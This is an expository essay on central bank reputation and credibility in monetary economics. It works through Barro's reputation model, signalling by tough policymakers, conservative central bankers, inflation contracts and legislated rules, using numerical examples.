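With b/a at 10 per cent, people in the worked case expect inflation of 2 per cent in year 6 and 5 per cent in each of years 7 to 10. A committed policymaker delivers zero throughout, so wages are too high and unemployment rises. If the benefit of surprise inflation comes through the public debt instead, the government's debts are worth more than lenders and taxpayers had expected, and it has to raise other taxes. Barro describes the committed policymaker as repeatedly biting the bullet. The economy suffers even though this policymaker has never broken his word, because people can't distinguish him from one who would.

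The 1984 version of Backus and Driffill's *Inflation and Reputation* similarly concludes that disinflation, the attempt to bring inflation down, can cause a recession even when prices are perfectly flexible. The more familiar explanation is that wages and prices adjust slowly, and a government that accepted only that explanation might try to make them more flexible. That wouldn't remove the cause if the recession comes from public doubt about the policymaker.

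In the worked case, the committed policymaker's losses total 2.2 over the whole game, while an opportunist's total 1.7 regardless of when he cheats. The opportunist imposes the same losses while he imitates the committed type, then gives the economy one year of surprise inflation. Society therefore does better if the policymaker turns out to be unable to keep a promise, an odd consequence that Barro himself points out.

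A country should still prefer committed policymakers to opportunists. What people expect depends on the pool, and a pool with more committed policymakers is better for everyone. If α₀ rises from 0.05 to 0.2, random imitation starts in year 8 instead of year 6, and the average loss falls from about 1.7 to 0.8. Rogoff suggests in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* that a country can judge which pool a candidate comes from by such things as his choice of career, his past statements and whether his friends are bankers.

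If everyone knew that the policymaker was an opportunist, the losses over the eleven years would be 5.5. Doubt about his type removes more than two thirds of that loss, while commitment, in the sense of a zero-inflation promise that everyone believed, would remove all of it. Backus and Driffill claim that the policy in their own model is at least as good as the time-inconsistent optimum and that it solves the problem of finding an optimal policy that people will believe. Barro's version doesn't support a claim that strong if the standard is a zero-inflation promise that nobody doubts.

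### Why good conduct does not calm expectations

People become steadily more confident in a policymaker who keeps inflation at zero. In the worked case, the probability that he is committed rises from 1 in 16 in year 7 to 1 in 2 in year 10. Yet expected inflation stays at 5 per cent over those years, which is higher than in year 0, when he had no record.

The two parts of the calculation cancel exactly. The policymaker is less and less likely to be an opportunist, but an opportunist still in office is more and more likely to inflate because the end is closer. The indifference condition explains the cancellation. If expected inflation were due to fall next year, every opportunist would wait to take advantage of the lower expectations. Nobody would inflate this year, so a clean record would not be evidence of the policymaker's type and couldn't bring expectations down.

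Barro calls this finding puzzling, and discouraging for anyone who hopes that reputation will lower expected inflation. To check whether it came from his simple cost function, he added a term for the harm that surprises do in either direction. Expected inflation then oscillated around a constant level, and he conjectured that more complicated costs would give much the same result. In Rogoff's variant, which has many different costs of breaking the promise, expected inflation can rise while the policymaker still has a clean record, so neither version shows years of good conduct gradually lowering it.

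A forecast made at the start of the game differs from the ones people make each year, because in year 0 nobody knows whether the policymaker will still have a clean record in year 8. Of the 1,000 policymakers, 200 are inflating in year 6, 600 in year 7, 800 in year 8, 900 in year 9 and 950 in year 10, so average inflation in those years is 2, 6, 8, 9 and 9.5 per cent. The constant 5 per cent forecast applies only to policymakers whom people have not yet found out.

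This makes expected inflation a poor measure of a central bank's reputation in Barro's sense. After several years of stable prices, expected inflation could still be 5 per cent even though people had become much more willing to believe that the bank was committed, because they had also become more worried about what it would do if it wasn't. An observer who looked only at expected inflation might wrongly conclude that the bank had gained no credibility.

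### Rational people who are wrong every year

Under a committed policymaker, people forecast too much inflation in every year from 6 to 10. They are using all the information they have, though a statistician who saw this record would probably conclude that they were irrational, or at least very slow to learn. Each year they face a real chance of a large surprise, which does not occur under this policymaker. The chance of five clean results in those years is 0.8 × 0.5⁴ = 0.05, which equals the share of committed policymakers in the pool.

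Barro compares this with the peso problem. When a government has fixed its exchange rate but people think it may devalue, they keep forecasting some devaluation. Their forecasts are wrong in the same direction as long as the rate holds, and a single large devaluation later balances the errors. He predicts that a long history covering many policymakers would show many small errors of this kind and a few large surprises in the opposite direction.

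The size of the contrast depends on the discount rate, r. When r is close to zero, people in years 7 to 10 expect 5 per cent inflation and get either 0 or 10 with equal probability, so their errors are equally large in both directions. When r is 50 per cent, they expect 2.5 per cent inflation, which is 2.5 points too high three times out of four and 7.5 points too low the fourth time. The pattern Barro describes is marked only when policymakers are fairly impatient.

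In practice, a short record can't show whether people were foolish or sensibly worried about something that didn't happen, because either would produce five years of errors in one direction.

### Does the public play strategically?

In Barro's model, as in his work with Gordon, the public consists of many separate people who each want to forecast inflation accurately. If they think inflation is equally likely to be 0 or 10 per cent, they expect 5 per cent.

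As Barro describes it, *Inflation and Reputation* allows expectations only two values, zero or the high rate. The public randomises between them, just as an opportunistic policymaker randomises between keeping the promise and breaking it. Barro objects that this can't be expected inflation in the ordinary sense, since a person who sees equal chances of 0 and 10 expects neither. An opportunist should start to randomise at the same point in both models. Barro attributes their other differences to how Backus and Driffill treat the public.

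Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime*, extend the uncertainty to both sides. After a change of regime, people don't know what policy the government will follow, and the government doesn't know how they will react. Both sides use mixed strategies and learn by Bayes' rule until the uncertainty is gone. Disinflation reduces output more if people doubt the government, and more still if the private sector refuses to give way on wages. In Barro's model, the government has nothing to learn about the public's resolve, so all the harm from doubt comes from uncertainty about the policymaker.

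Barro thinks the two-sided game is unsuitable for a private sector made up of many independent people. It might suit a single trade union that bargains over wages for the entire economy, but he asks why the government would then want surprise inflation. The motive was that individuals work too little for the good of society, and a private sector able to act as one could presumably correct that itself. This challenge is fair but perhaps not decisive, because a union that bargains for people with jobs and ignores those without them could push wages too high, which would again give the government a motive for surprise inflation.

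The choice between the models therefore depends on how a country sets its wages. If a few large bargainers set them, the government may not know whether those bargainers will give way. Barro's account of the public seems better when wages are set in millions of separate contracts, because no individual can gain by holding out.

### Where the doubt comes from, and when the game ends

Barro's model produces one outcome for each starting belief, but it doesn't explain the belief. Rogoff calls the belief a free parameter that matters for the predictions, and would like a theory of how it changes from one policymaker to the next. The outcome also depends on what people think a committed policymaker is like. John Vickers showed that a policymaker who merely dislikes inflation more than others do may be able to prove it by deflating. *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information* finds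 that low or zero inflation still occurs when uncertainty about the government's preferences is somewhat broader.

Rogoff is also sceptical about the last year. An opportunist in Barro's model wants what is good for society, so he should also care about what happens after he leaves office. If he inflates in year 10, people may well conclude that the next central banker is more likely to be an opportunist too. He could ignore this only if his successor were drawn at random from a very large pool whose composition people already knew. A policymaker who cared only about the revenue he could raise while in office would not have this concern, but Rogoff observes that countries with such policymakers usually don't fix terms of office in advance.

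The end of the game matters because all the inflation in the worked case occurs in the last five years. A less definite end might preserve the long stretch in which imitation is certain but change everything after it. Rogoff thinks the results about the final years may be the least robust in these models.

Elections are one natural deadline. Backus and Driffill remark in passing that their model produces something like a political business cycle, with higher average inflation towards the end of a term. Average output doesn't rise before elections, because the booms under opportunists cancel the recessions under committed policymakers. Rogoff replies that, on the evidence, governments distort policy most before elections in which they are standing again, whereas the model predicts the most inflation from a policymaker who is about to leave for good.

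## How the result depends on who the committed type is

The committed policymaker in Barro's model delivers zero inflation every year because he can't do anything else. Rogoff calls such a policymaker a robot. An opportunist can look exactly like him by also delivering zero inflation. A central banker whom people consider tough is more likely to be someone who dislikes inflation more than others do, and who can choose how to respond to the public's doubts.

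### A tough policymaker who can prove it

Vickers (1986), in *Signalling in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, puts two types of policymaker into Barro and Gordon's inflation game. A "dry" policymaker worries more about inflation than unemployment, and a "wet" one worries more about unemployment. Both want people to think they are dry, because people expect less inflation from a dry policymaker.

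An example with two years and no discounting shows how a dry policymaker can prove what he is. Suppose the wet policymaker's b/a is 10 per cent, and the dry one minds inflation five times as much, so his b/a is 2 per cent. In year 2 neither has a reputation to protect, so they inflate at 10 and 2 per cent. Let x be the policymaker's own b/a, and divide his losses by his own a. Choosing inflation of π in year 1 instead of x then raises his loss that year by (x − π)²/2. If this convinces people that he is dry, they expect inflation of 2 per cent in year 2 instead of the 10 per cent they would expect from a wet policymaker, which lowers his loss in year 2 by 8x.

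| | Wet | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation he would choose with no reputation to protect | 10% | 2% |
| Gain if people think he is dry | 80 | 16 |
| Cost to him of zero inflation in year 1 | 50 | 2 |
| Lowest inflation he would accept to be thought dry | −2.6% | −3.7% |

Zero inflation doesn't show people which type the policymaker is here, because a wet one would accept a loss of 50 to gain 80. But if prices fall by 3 per cent, people can be sure that the policymaker is dry, since a wet one would lose more from doing this than he could gain. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, in which the types act differently and so reveal themselves. In a pooling equilibrium, the types act alike and people learn nothing about which one they face, as in the early years of Barro's game.

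A dry policymaker proves itself through an unexpected fall in prices, which raises unemployment. Expected inflation then drops, whereas in Barro's model good conduct never lowers it. Both models predict a recession under a tough policymaker. Barro's committed policymaker tolerates a recession caused by the public's doubts, while a dry policymaker deliberately makes the recession worse to end those doubts.

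Any fall in prices between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent could prove that the policymaker is dry, if the public required that much. Vickers tries several techniques for eliminating surplus equilibria, and one kind survives them all, in which the dry policymaker does the minimum needed to persuade the public. He also considers the public's uncertainty broadly good for welfare, because it allows signalling that wouldn't otherwise occur. But that must depend on how much deflation the proof requires. In the example, prices fall by at least 2.6 per cent in a year when they would otherwise have risen by 2 per cent, and under this cost function the fall does more harm than the rise would have done.

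### When the other type copies anyway

The dry policymaker can prove himself by deflating only if he will accept a larger fall in prices than the wet policymaker would accept to imitate him, and fairly small changes to the example reverse this. If he minds inflation ten times as much as the wet policymaker, instead of five times, he cares so little about employment that he gains almost nothing from lower expectations. He would then accept a fall in prices of only 3.2 per cent to win the public's trust. The wet policymaker would accept 3.4 per cent, so a very dry policymaker can't prove himself by deflating.

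A longer future has the same effect. With two years left after the signal, both policymakers would accept a fall in prices of up to 6 per cent. With three, the dry one would accept up to 7.8 per cent and the wet one up to 8.8, because a wet policymaker posing as dry can benefit from low inflation expectations for longer before he gives himself away. Rogoff likewise notes that a policymaker tempted by inflation may prefer to reveal himself when not too many periods are left.

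Pooling and separation can thus come from almost the same model. John Driffill set out to reconcile them in *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*. He models uncertainty about preferences more broadly, which keeps the low or zero inflation of the pooling models and also explains the separation that Vickers had found.

Driffill also added random shocks, so the government can't control inflation exactly and people can't see exactly what it did. He concluded, tentatively, that this substantially weakens the discipline that reputation imposes. In Barro's model, even slight inflation exposes an opportunist for certain. Once shocks can cause inflation too, an opportunist can inflate a little and people may blame a shock.

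Real policymakers may fall somewhere between pooling and separation. In *First Impressions Matter*, Hansen and McMahon (2015) studied votes on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates. Their signalling model predicts that all members become less tough on inflation over time, and that those who give more weight to output change more. The votes strongly support both predictions. If the members who care most about output also soften the most, their early votes were probably partly meant to make them look tough, and a new member's toughness is weak evidence of how that member will vote later.

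### Many degrees of commitment

In Rogoff's variant of Barro's model, every policymaker can break the promise, but doing so brings a loss that differs between policymakers, such as the trouble of getting a law on money growth repealed. Let b/a be the unit of inflation, so that a surprise gains the policymaker 1/2, and let c/2 be his one-off loss from breaking the promise. People know only that c is equally likely to take any value between 0 and some number μ above 1. Policymakers with c above 1 keep the promise even in the last year, because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. The others all break it at some point, and those with the lowest c do so first, because postponing the loss benefits a policymaker more when his c is high.

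If a policymaker with cost c is exactly indifferent between breaking the promise this year and next year, then expected inflation next year must be

(1 − r(1 − c))/2

With c = 0 this is Barro's formula. But as policymakers with low c drop out, the marginal policymaker has a higher c, and he will wait unless expected inflation next year is higher. If the discount rate is 50 per cent, μ is 1.25 and b/a is 10 per cent, one policymaker in five never breaks the promise. Expected inflation in the last four years is then 1.6, 3.0, 3.8 and 4.5 per cent, as long as the policymaker has kept the promise so far. In Barro's model it would settle at 2.5 per cent.

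Rogoff found a second possible outcome in which nobody keeps the promise. Suppose people are certain that every policymaker will inflate every year, and would still believe this after a year without inflation. A policymaker with c = 1.2 then loses 1 in each year he keeps the promise. If he breaks it, he loses 1.1 in the first year but only 0.5 in each later year, so he inflates from the first year, as people expected. Bayes' rule can't correct their belief because the year without inflation that would test it never happens.

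This outcome disappears if some policymakers can't inflate. A year without inflation would then have an obvious explanation, that the policymaker is one of them, and people would have to lower their inflation expectations. Barro's assumption that such policymakers exist therefore matters even when they are rare, because it limits what the public can reasonably believe about everyone else.

Rogoff's variant leaves two of his own objections to Barro's model unanswered. It still takes the public's starting beliefs as given and needs a known last year. To justify the last year, he suggests that the law might have a known expiry date, or that a new payments technology might be due that would make the law's definition of money meaningless.

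### Choosing which promise to make

So far the promise has been zero inflation, and the policymaker has decided only whether to keep it. In *Reputation and the Credibility of Inflation Plans* (Kostadinov and Roldán, 2024), the government first chooses what to promise. It announces a path of inflation targets that starts at one rate and moves towards another at a chosen speed. For each possible path, there may be a stubborn government that will follow it whatever happens. An opportunistic government picks one of these stubborn governments to imitate, knowing it will be tempted to depart from the plan later.

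A random error separates the inflation the government aims for from the inflation people see. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of one percentage point, people think the government is equally likely to be stubborn or opportunistic, and they believe an opportunist would aim for 2 per cent. If inflation turns out to be 2.5 per cent, the probability that the government is stubborn falls from 0.5 to 0.27 with a target of 1 per cent, but only to 0.43 with a target of 1.6 per cent. A more ambitious target therefore makes the same inflation rate more damaging to the government's reputation. It also makes the government want to overshoot by more, because surprise inflation does less harm when it starts from a low rate.

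A promise of zero inflation for ever is best only if people are already sure that the government will keep it. Kostadinov and Roldán find that otherwise the government does better to announce a gradual disinflation that ends somewhat above zero. In their model, output today depends on the inflation people expect next period. A fairly high target now is easy to keep. A lower target next period gives the government a reason to keep the current one, because people will expect that lower inflation only if they still trust the government. At intermediate levels of initial reputation, the average plan starts at about half the inflation rate under discretion and falls to about a tenth of that rate, covering roughly half the remaining distance each quarter. Past inflation has no effect on current inflation in this economy, although an outsider who saw the gradual decline might think that inflation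 had momentum and that the government was avoiding a recession.

For the same reason, the government benefits from a rule that adds part of any overshoot to the next target. The rule keeps that target within reach, which makes the plan more credible, even though it looks like weakness. A government that could bind itself would not need such a rule and would bring inflation down to essentially zero in about a year and a half.

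These numerical results come from one set of assumed values and describe a tendency. As initial reputation approaches zero, the government announces a falling path about 65 per cent of the time and a flat or rising one otherwise. It mixes its announcements because people also learn from which plan it chooses, so the most attractive promises start with the least trust. For example, suppose that one government in five is stubborn. If opportunists announce a plan exactly as often as stubborn governments do, the probability that a government announcing it is stubborn stays at 0.2. If they announce it twice as often, that probability falls to 0.11 before the government has done anything.

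After the announcement, an opportunist can't expect to improve his reputation. If people think he will follow the plan exactly, they learn nothing when he does, and if they think he will depart from it, his reputation falls on average. All he can do is choose a plan that he will have good reasons to keep. Which promises people believe depends on which stubborn governments they think exist, since anyone who announces a plan that no such government would choose is immediately revealed as an opportunist.

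### A committed policymaker who wants to be recognised

In *Evolving Reputation for Commitment* (King and Lu, 2025), the policymaker who can bind himself chooses the inflation plan. He announces the best plan he can find, given how people will learn from the results, and then carries it out. The opportunist makes the same announcements, because different ones would reveal his type, but sets whatever inflation he prefers each period. People again see inflation only with random errors.

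The two policymakers behave more alike when reputation is high. People then expect low inflation, which already keeps output close to what the opportunist wants, so he has less to gain from inflating. When reputation is low, the gap between the two widens, because the committed policymaker has more reason to show his type quickly. Like Vickers's dry policymaker, he is toughest when his reputation is lowest. King and Lu use this behavior to help explain the American disinflation of the early 1980s.

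King and Lu's opportunist cares only about the current period, so concern for his reputation never restrains him. He inflates less when his reputation is high only because people then expect low inflation, which leaves him less tempted. King and Lu say their method could handle an opportunist who looks ahead, but they leave that for later work. Their model therefore shows how people might come to recognise commitment, but it is less useful for judging whether reputation can replace it.

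These two models seem to imply opposite policies for a government with a poor reputation. In Kostadinov and Roldán's model, the government should promise a gradual disinflation, because it expects to be tempted to break its promises and needs targets it will still want to meet next year. In King and Lu's, the government can bind itself, so it benefits from making a clear break that an opportunist would find hard to copy.

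### What good conduct shows when governments change

In Barro's model, a policymaker exposed as an opportunist stays exposed, because his type never changes. King and Lu allow the policymaker to be replaced. People see the replacement, and the new policymaker starts with a randomly drawn reputation that may depend partly on his predecessor's. A breach therefore damages the institution's reputation for a while, but not permanently.

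Trust can also return if people can't see the change, for example when the same ministers stay in office but their aims shift. Suppose that each year an opportunistic government has a 5 per cent chance of becoming committed, a committed one has a 5 per cent chance of becoming opportunistic, and an opportunist behaves well half the time. A breach reduces the probability that the government is committed to zero. A year later it is 5 per cent, and it rises to 14, 27 and 43 per cent over the next three clean years. The probability can never exceed 95 per cent, however long the record, because the government may have changed since the last good year. A breach therefore does less lasting damage to trust than it would if governments never changed, but a long record is also less reassuring.

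To infer commitment from good conduct, an observer has to know how likely each type was to behave well and whether the type could have changed since. Even a committed government may miss its target through bad luck. If a committed government has a good year with probability 0.9 and an opportunistic one with probability 0.6, three good years raise the observer's belief that the government is committed from 20 to 46 per cent, provided that its type stays the same. The observer also needs to know what a committed government would do. If people expect a tough policymaker to prove himself by letting prices fall, a first year of stable prices makes them less confident that he is tough.

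## Laws, independent central banks and contracts as partial commitment

A good record is often weak evidence of commitment, and the public may settle on pessimistic expectations however patient the government is. A country that doesn't want to rely on reputation can restrict what its central bank may do, choose a particular kind of person to run it, or reward that person for low inflation. All of these have drawbacks. Nobody can foresee every problem, so a rule that prevents surprise inflation will sometimes stop the bank from doing something useful. Rogoff sees the institutions that have developed in response to time inconsistency as a compromise between full flexibility and binding commitment.

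### Credibility against flexibility

In the simple inflation game, a central bank that could bind itself to zero inflation would lose nothing by doing so. This changes if the economy suffers supply shocks, such as a sudden rise in the price of oil, after people have fixed their wages but before the bank sets inflation. Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, uses a model whose simplest version is

y = π − πᵉ + ε

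L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

Here y is output relative to its natural level, ε is the shock, and L is the loss to society, which the bank tries to minimise. The bank would like output to be k above its natural level, and λ is the weight it gives to output relative to inflation. Under discretion it chooses

π = λk − λε/(1 + λ)

The term λk is average inflation, which people expect and which benefits nobody. The rest is the bank's response to shocks, which is useful because letting inflation rise after a bad shock softens the fall in output. An ideal rule would remove λk and keep this response, but a rule of zero inflation every year removes both.

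*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) argues that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. This is a partial commitment because the banker is free to set policy but is less tempted to inflate, and people know it. The drawback is that he also does too little to stabilize output after a shock.

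Suppose λ = 1, k is 2 per cent, and shocks have a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The best banker then puts about three times as much weight on inflation as society does. The losses below exclude the 2 units that monetary policy cannot remove, which arise because average output is 2 per cent below what the government would like.

| Arrangement | Average inflation | Fall in output after a bad shock of 2% | Average loss |
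|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2% | 1% | 3.0 |
| Zero inflation every year | 0% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Rogoff's banker | 0.6% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Ideal rule | 0% | 1% | 1.0 |

Rogoff showed that the best weight for a central banker to put on inflation is large but finite. If the banker shares society's preferences, making him slightly tougher on inflation noticeably reduces its average. His response to shocks gets worse, but this does almost no harm because the original response was right. If he cares only about inflation, letting him care a little about output helps a lot after shocks and adds very little to the harm from average inflation. In the example, even discretion is better than zero inflation every year once the standard deviation of the shocks exceeds about 2.8 per cent.

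The ideal rule is hard to enforce because someone has to check what the shock was. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2002) consider a central bank with private information about the economy. They find that a well-designed rule has to balance the benefit of letting the bank use that information against the risk that it will be tempted to stimulate the economy.

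### Letting the government overrule the bank at a cost

In 1992 Susanne Lohmann proposed keeping the tough central banker but letting the government dismiss him at some loss to itself. The banker then follows his own judgment after ordinary shocks. After an extreme one, he concedes enough to the government that it never dismisses him.

In the example, if expected inflation is held at 0.6 per cent, the government would gain only 0.5 by overruling Rogoff's banker in a year without a shock, and 1.5 after a shock that lowers output by 2 per cent. If dismissing him means a loss of 2 for the government, he can ignore it in both cases. After a shock of 6 per cent, the government would gain 5.2 by overruling him, so he raises inflation from the 2 per cent he would prefer to 2.9 per cent, just enough to make dismissal not worth the loss. The government would have chosen 4.3 per cent.

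If the government lost nothing by dismissing the banker, it would have ordinary discretion, and if the loss were unlimited, the country would be stuck with the banker's response to every shock. For losses in between, the outcome depends on what people expect. If they came to expect 2 per cent inflation, the government would gain 2.5 by overruling the banker after the smaller shock, so he would have to give way then too. That would partly justify the higher expectations.

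Governments face the same choice over exchange rates. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that policymakers hold back from strong commitments largely because these are harder to abandon when circumstances change.

### Contracts, targets and published forecasts

A performance contract could in principle remove the inflation bias without making the bank less flexible. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that tying the central banker's reward to the inflation rate is enough in the one-period model. In the example, a penalty of λk = 2 for each percentage point of inflation exactly offsets the temptation to inflate. The penalty per point is the same whether inflation is high or low, so it doesn't change how the banker responds to a shock. Average inflation is zero, and the outcome is the same as under the ideal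 rule. Walsh found that the contract works even if only the central bank knows the shock, since it depends on inflation alone.

This simple contract works only if the banker shares society's preferences. Otherwise it needs more complicated incentives, as Walsh (1995) points out in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*. Herrendorf and Lockwood raise a different problem in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*. If wage setters learn something about the shock before they sign wage contracts, the inflation bias varies from year to year, and a fixed penalty removes only its average. Appointing a tough central banker as well may then be worthwhile.

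Economists have also disagreed about whether the contract's cost to the government makes it less attractive. In *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!*, Chortareas and Miller (2006) reply that critics who think it does are assuming away the real constraint that the banker has to find the job worth taking.

New Zealand came closest to trying such a contract. Its government set targets by a defined procedure and held the central bank accountable for them, though in 1995 Walsh thought the system had not yet had a real test.

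An inflation target can have the same effect as Walsh's penalty. Lars Svensson shows in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that, if shocks to output don't persist, the right target is the inflation rate that is best for society minus the inflation bias. In the example, the government would tell the bank to aim for −2 per cent, and the bank would deliver zero on average. This is a better outcome than under Rogoff's banker, but the bank must miss its target by 2 points year after year while everyone still takes the target seriously. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* adds that a penalty works better than a target if the government is unsure of the banker's preferences, because that uncertainty causes less variation in inflation under a penalty.

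Inflation targets are hard to enforce because inflation responds late to policy. The economist Bennett McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, says that easier policy raises output within two or three months but raises inflation only after one or two years. By then it is hard to tell a bad decision from bad luck. If the central bank publishes its inflation forecast, people can judge a decision when the bank makes it, by checking whether the forecast under that policy is close to the target. The bank could publish a false forecast, so this helps only if outsiders can check the forecast against their own.

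### Does delegation only move the problem?

McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) had attacked this literature for presuming that an unbound central bank will inflate. In his view, the bank's average inflation rate need not depend on how it responds to shocks, so it can drop the inflation bias λk and keep its flexibility. Alan Blinder similarly argued that policymakers don't try to push output above its natural level. If McCallum and Blinder are right about how central bankers behave, k is zero and the inflation bias disappears. Bilbiie shows that commitment can still be useful in that case. If inflation today depends on expected future inflation, the bank gains by promising to stay tough after a shock has passed, but it will later want to break that promise.

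McCallum's other objection is that a government tempted to inflate is equally tempted to ignore or rewrite the central banker's contract once people have fixed their wages, so delegation "merely" relocates the problem. The same puzzle arises when a national government tries to stop its regions from borrowing too much. Dovis and Kirpalani (2017), in *Fiscal Rules, Bailouts, and Reputation in Federal Governments*, ask why a government that can't commit to refusing bailouts should be able to commit to borrowing limits and penalties.

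Bilbiie goes further and claims that the government would never choose the ideal contract in the first place, but his proof assumes that the government takes expectations as given when it writes the contract. If wage setters see the contract before they set wages, and the government can't change it until the year is over, the government does want the ideal penalty, because the penalty lowers expected inflation. I think McCallum's version of the objection, that the government will want to change the contract later, is stronger.

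The usual reply is that changing a law is slow, public and costly. Giordani and Spagnolo's *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* argues along these lines that political institutions get in the way of rewriting the contract. Cost and delay protect the contract in different ways.

Whether the government leaves the contract alone depends on how its loss from changing it varies with the size of the change. Bilbiie assumes that the loss rises with the square of the change, so weakening the penalty slightly does the government almost no harm, and it always weakens the penalty somewhat. If the loss is large enough that the government keeps nine tenths of the penalty, average inflation in the example is 0.2 per cent. If the government minds only changes from last year's contract, it removes a tenth of the remaining penalty every year, and average inflation reaches 1.3 per cent after ten years.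 Bilbiie concludes that delegation works fully only if the government is infinitely averse to changing the contract.

That conclusion doesn't hold if even the smallest change requires an act of parliament or the dismissal of a governor. In the example, once people expect zero inflation, the government gains 1 by scrapping the penalty, whatever the shock. A fixed loss of more than 1 for making any change therefore protects the entire contract.

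Delay can protect the contract even if the government faces no penalty for repealing it. If repeal takes two years and most wage agreements last one, workers will see it coming and ask for higher wages, so the government gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Delay is less effective if the government wants to reduce the real value of its debt, because someone who holds a ten-year bond at a fixed interest rate can't renegotiate when parliament starts debating repeal.

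Making a law difficult and slow to change doesn't help if the government can get its way without changing it, for example by pressuring the central bank's governor. As Bilbiie reports it, McCallum's example of a law that doesn't bind is the gold standard, which the United States abandoned in practice without ever abolishing it in law. New Zealand has also changed its inflation contract more than once.

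### Rules that a policymaker may not follow

*An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models partial commitment by supposing that a central bank announces the best plan and then abandons it with a fixed probability that everyone knows. In one example, people expect average inflation of 0.1 per cent if the chance that the bank abandons its promise is 10 per cent, and 0.7 per cent if the chance is 50 per cent.

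In *Rules without Commitment*, Dovis and Kirpalani (2019) model a policymaker who is either committed or opportunistic. Each year someone else, such as a legislature, sets the rule. People then form expectations, and the policymaker acts. Neither the public nor the legislature knows which type he is, but people learn from what he does.

The choice of rule affects what people learn about the policymaker. If the legislature demands zero inflation, an impatient opportunist disobeys, and people know by the end of the year which kind of policymaker they have. If it demands something easier, both kinds comply and people learn nothing. The table compares the zero-inflation rule with the strictest rule that an opportunist would follow, in the same example, without shocks and with next year counting for a fifth as much as this year.

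| Chance that the policymaker is committed | Rule | Expected inflation | Loss this year | Average loss next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Zero inflation | 1.3% | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 20% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| 95% | Zero inflation | 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.11 | 0.05 |

If trust is low, the stricter rule raises expected inflation, because people think the policymaker will probably break it. It also does harm the year after, because people have then found out whether he is an opportunist, which is worse on average than staying uncertain. At a reputation of 50 per cent, a zero rule brings a loss of 0.67. If people knew the policymaker's type, the loss would be 2 for an opportunist and zero for a committed policymaker, which averages 1. If trust is high, the legislature should demand zero inflation and accept that an opportunist will expose himself.

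Dovis and Kirpalani apply this to bank rescues. They think regulators had little credibility after the 2008 bailouts, and that their model supports rules that allow partial bailouts and that regulators would actually follow. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform passed after the crisis, instead set very strict limits on bailouts.

Dovis and Kirpalani also find that a rule should be transparent when trust in the policymaker is low and opaque when trust is high. Transparency makes an opportunist fear exposure, while opacity lets people blame a breach on noise and keep trusting the policymaker. Rogoff thought that a trusted central bank had more to lose from obscurity, because people would punish it for honest mistakes. Dovis and Kirpalani differ from him because they see continued trust in an opportunist as a benefit.

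The case for easier rules depends on several assumptions. The opportunist in the table is very impatient, and a patient one would follow the zero rule even at low levels of trust. If the game has no end and people can respond to a breach with lasting distrust, the strict rule is part of the best outcome whenever there is any chance that the policymaker is committed. If the policymaker chooses the rule himself, a committed one who is patient enough may choose a strict rule so that people recognise him, even when the legislature would prefer that they stay unsure whether he is committed.

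The legislature also has a time-inconsistency problem. At some levels of trust, it would like to promise an easy rule this year and a strict one next year, because an opportunist has more reason to protect his reputation if a strict rule is coming. But when next year arrives, the legislature prefers another easy rule.

### When rules replace reputation and when they support it

A law that makes surprise inflation impossible replaces reputation. The government gives up flexibility and no longer needs people to trust it, but it can't earn their trust either, since an opportunist bound by the law would behave exactly like a committed policymaker. *Credible Reforms* (Xandri, 2016) describes a government that can place binding limits on its own discretion. It could keep full discretion if people believed its reform had solved the problem, but otherwise it has to give some up to win their trust.

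This seems to contradict Dovis and Kirpalani, who recommend easier rules when trust is low. But the government in Xandri's model can enforce the limits it sets, while the legislature in theirs can't. A country with little credibility should therefore choose strict rules if it can enforce them and easier ones if it can't.

Rules that replace trust may also weaken it later. In Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos's *Rulebooks in Relational Contracts*, a firm whose workers doubt its promises falls back on standard work rules. The rules keep the relationship going, but it becomes less efficient and less able to survive the next shock.

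Law and reputation can together sustain a promise that neither could sustain alone. In Barro and Gordon's model with a discount factor of 0.5, the government gains 0.5 by breaking a promise of zero inflation and loses only 0.25 from the year of distrust that follows, so reputation alone doesn't stop it. If the government also had to dismiss the governor to break the promise, and lost another 0.25 by doing so, it would have no reason to break it. Driffill and Rotondi use similar reasoning against McCallum in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*. They argue that if a government loses something by replacing a central banker, delegation allows more economies to sustain zero inflation.

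Independence can also help without binding anyone, by giving the decision to someone more patient. McCallum defended it this way in 2010, arguing that a central bank insulated from daily political pressure can take account of the inflation that follows the boom. In Barro and Gordon's model, making the policymaker more patient by raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the best sustainable inflation rate from 3.3 to 0.5 per cent.

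Reputation also supports the law, because much of the cost of changing a central bank's contract may be lost trust. Bilbiie suggests interpreting his cost of changing the contract partly as a loss of reputation in financial markets. If the whole cost were reputational, the law would add no penalty of its own, but it would still make a breach easier to see. People can see a government dismiss the governor, but they may not be able to tell whether 4 per cent inflation came from a bad forecast or a broken promise.

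## What the history of inflation shows about central bank reputation

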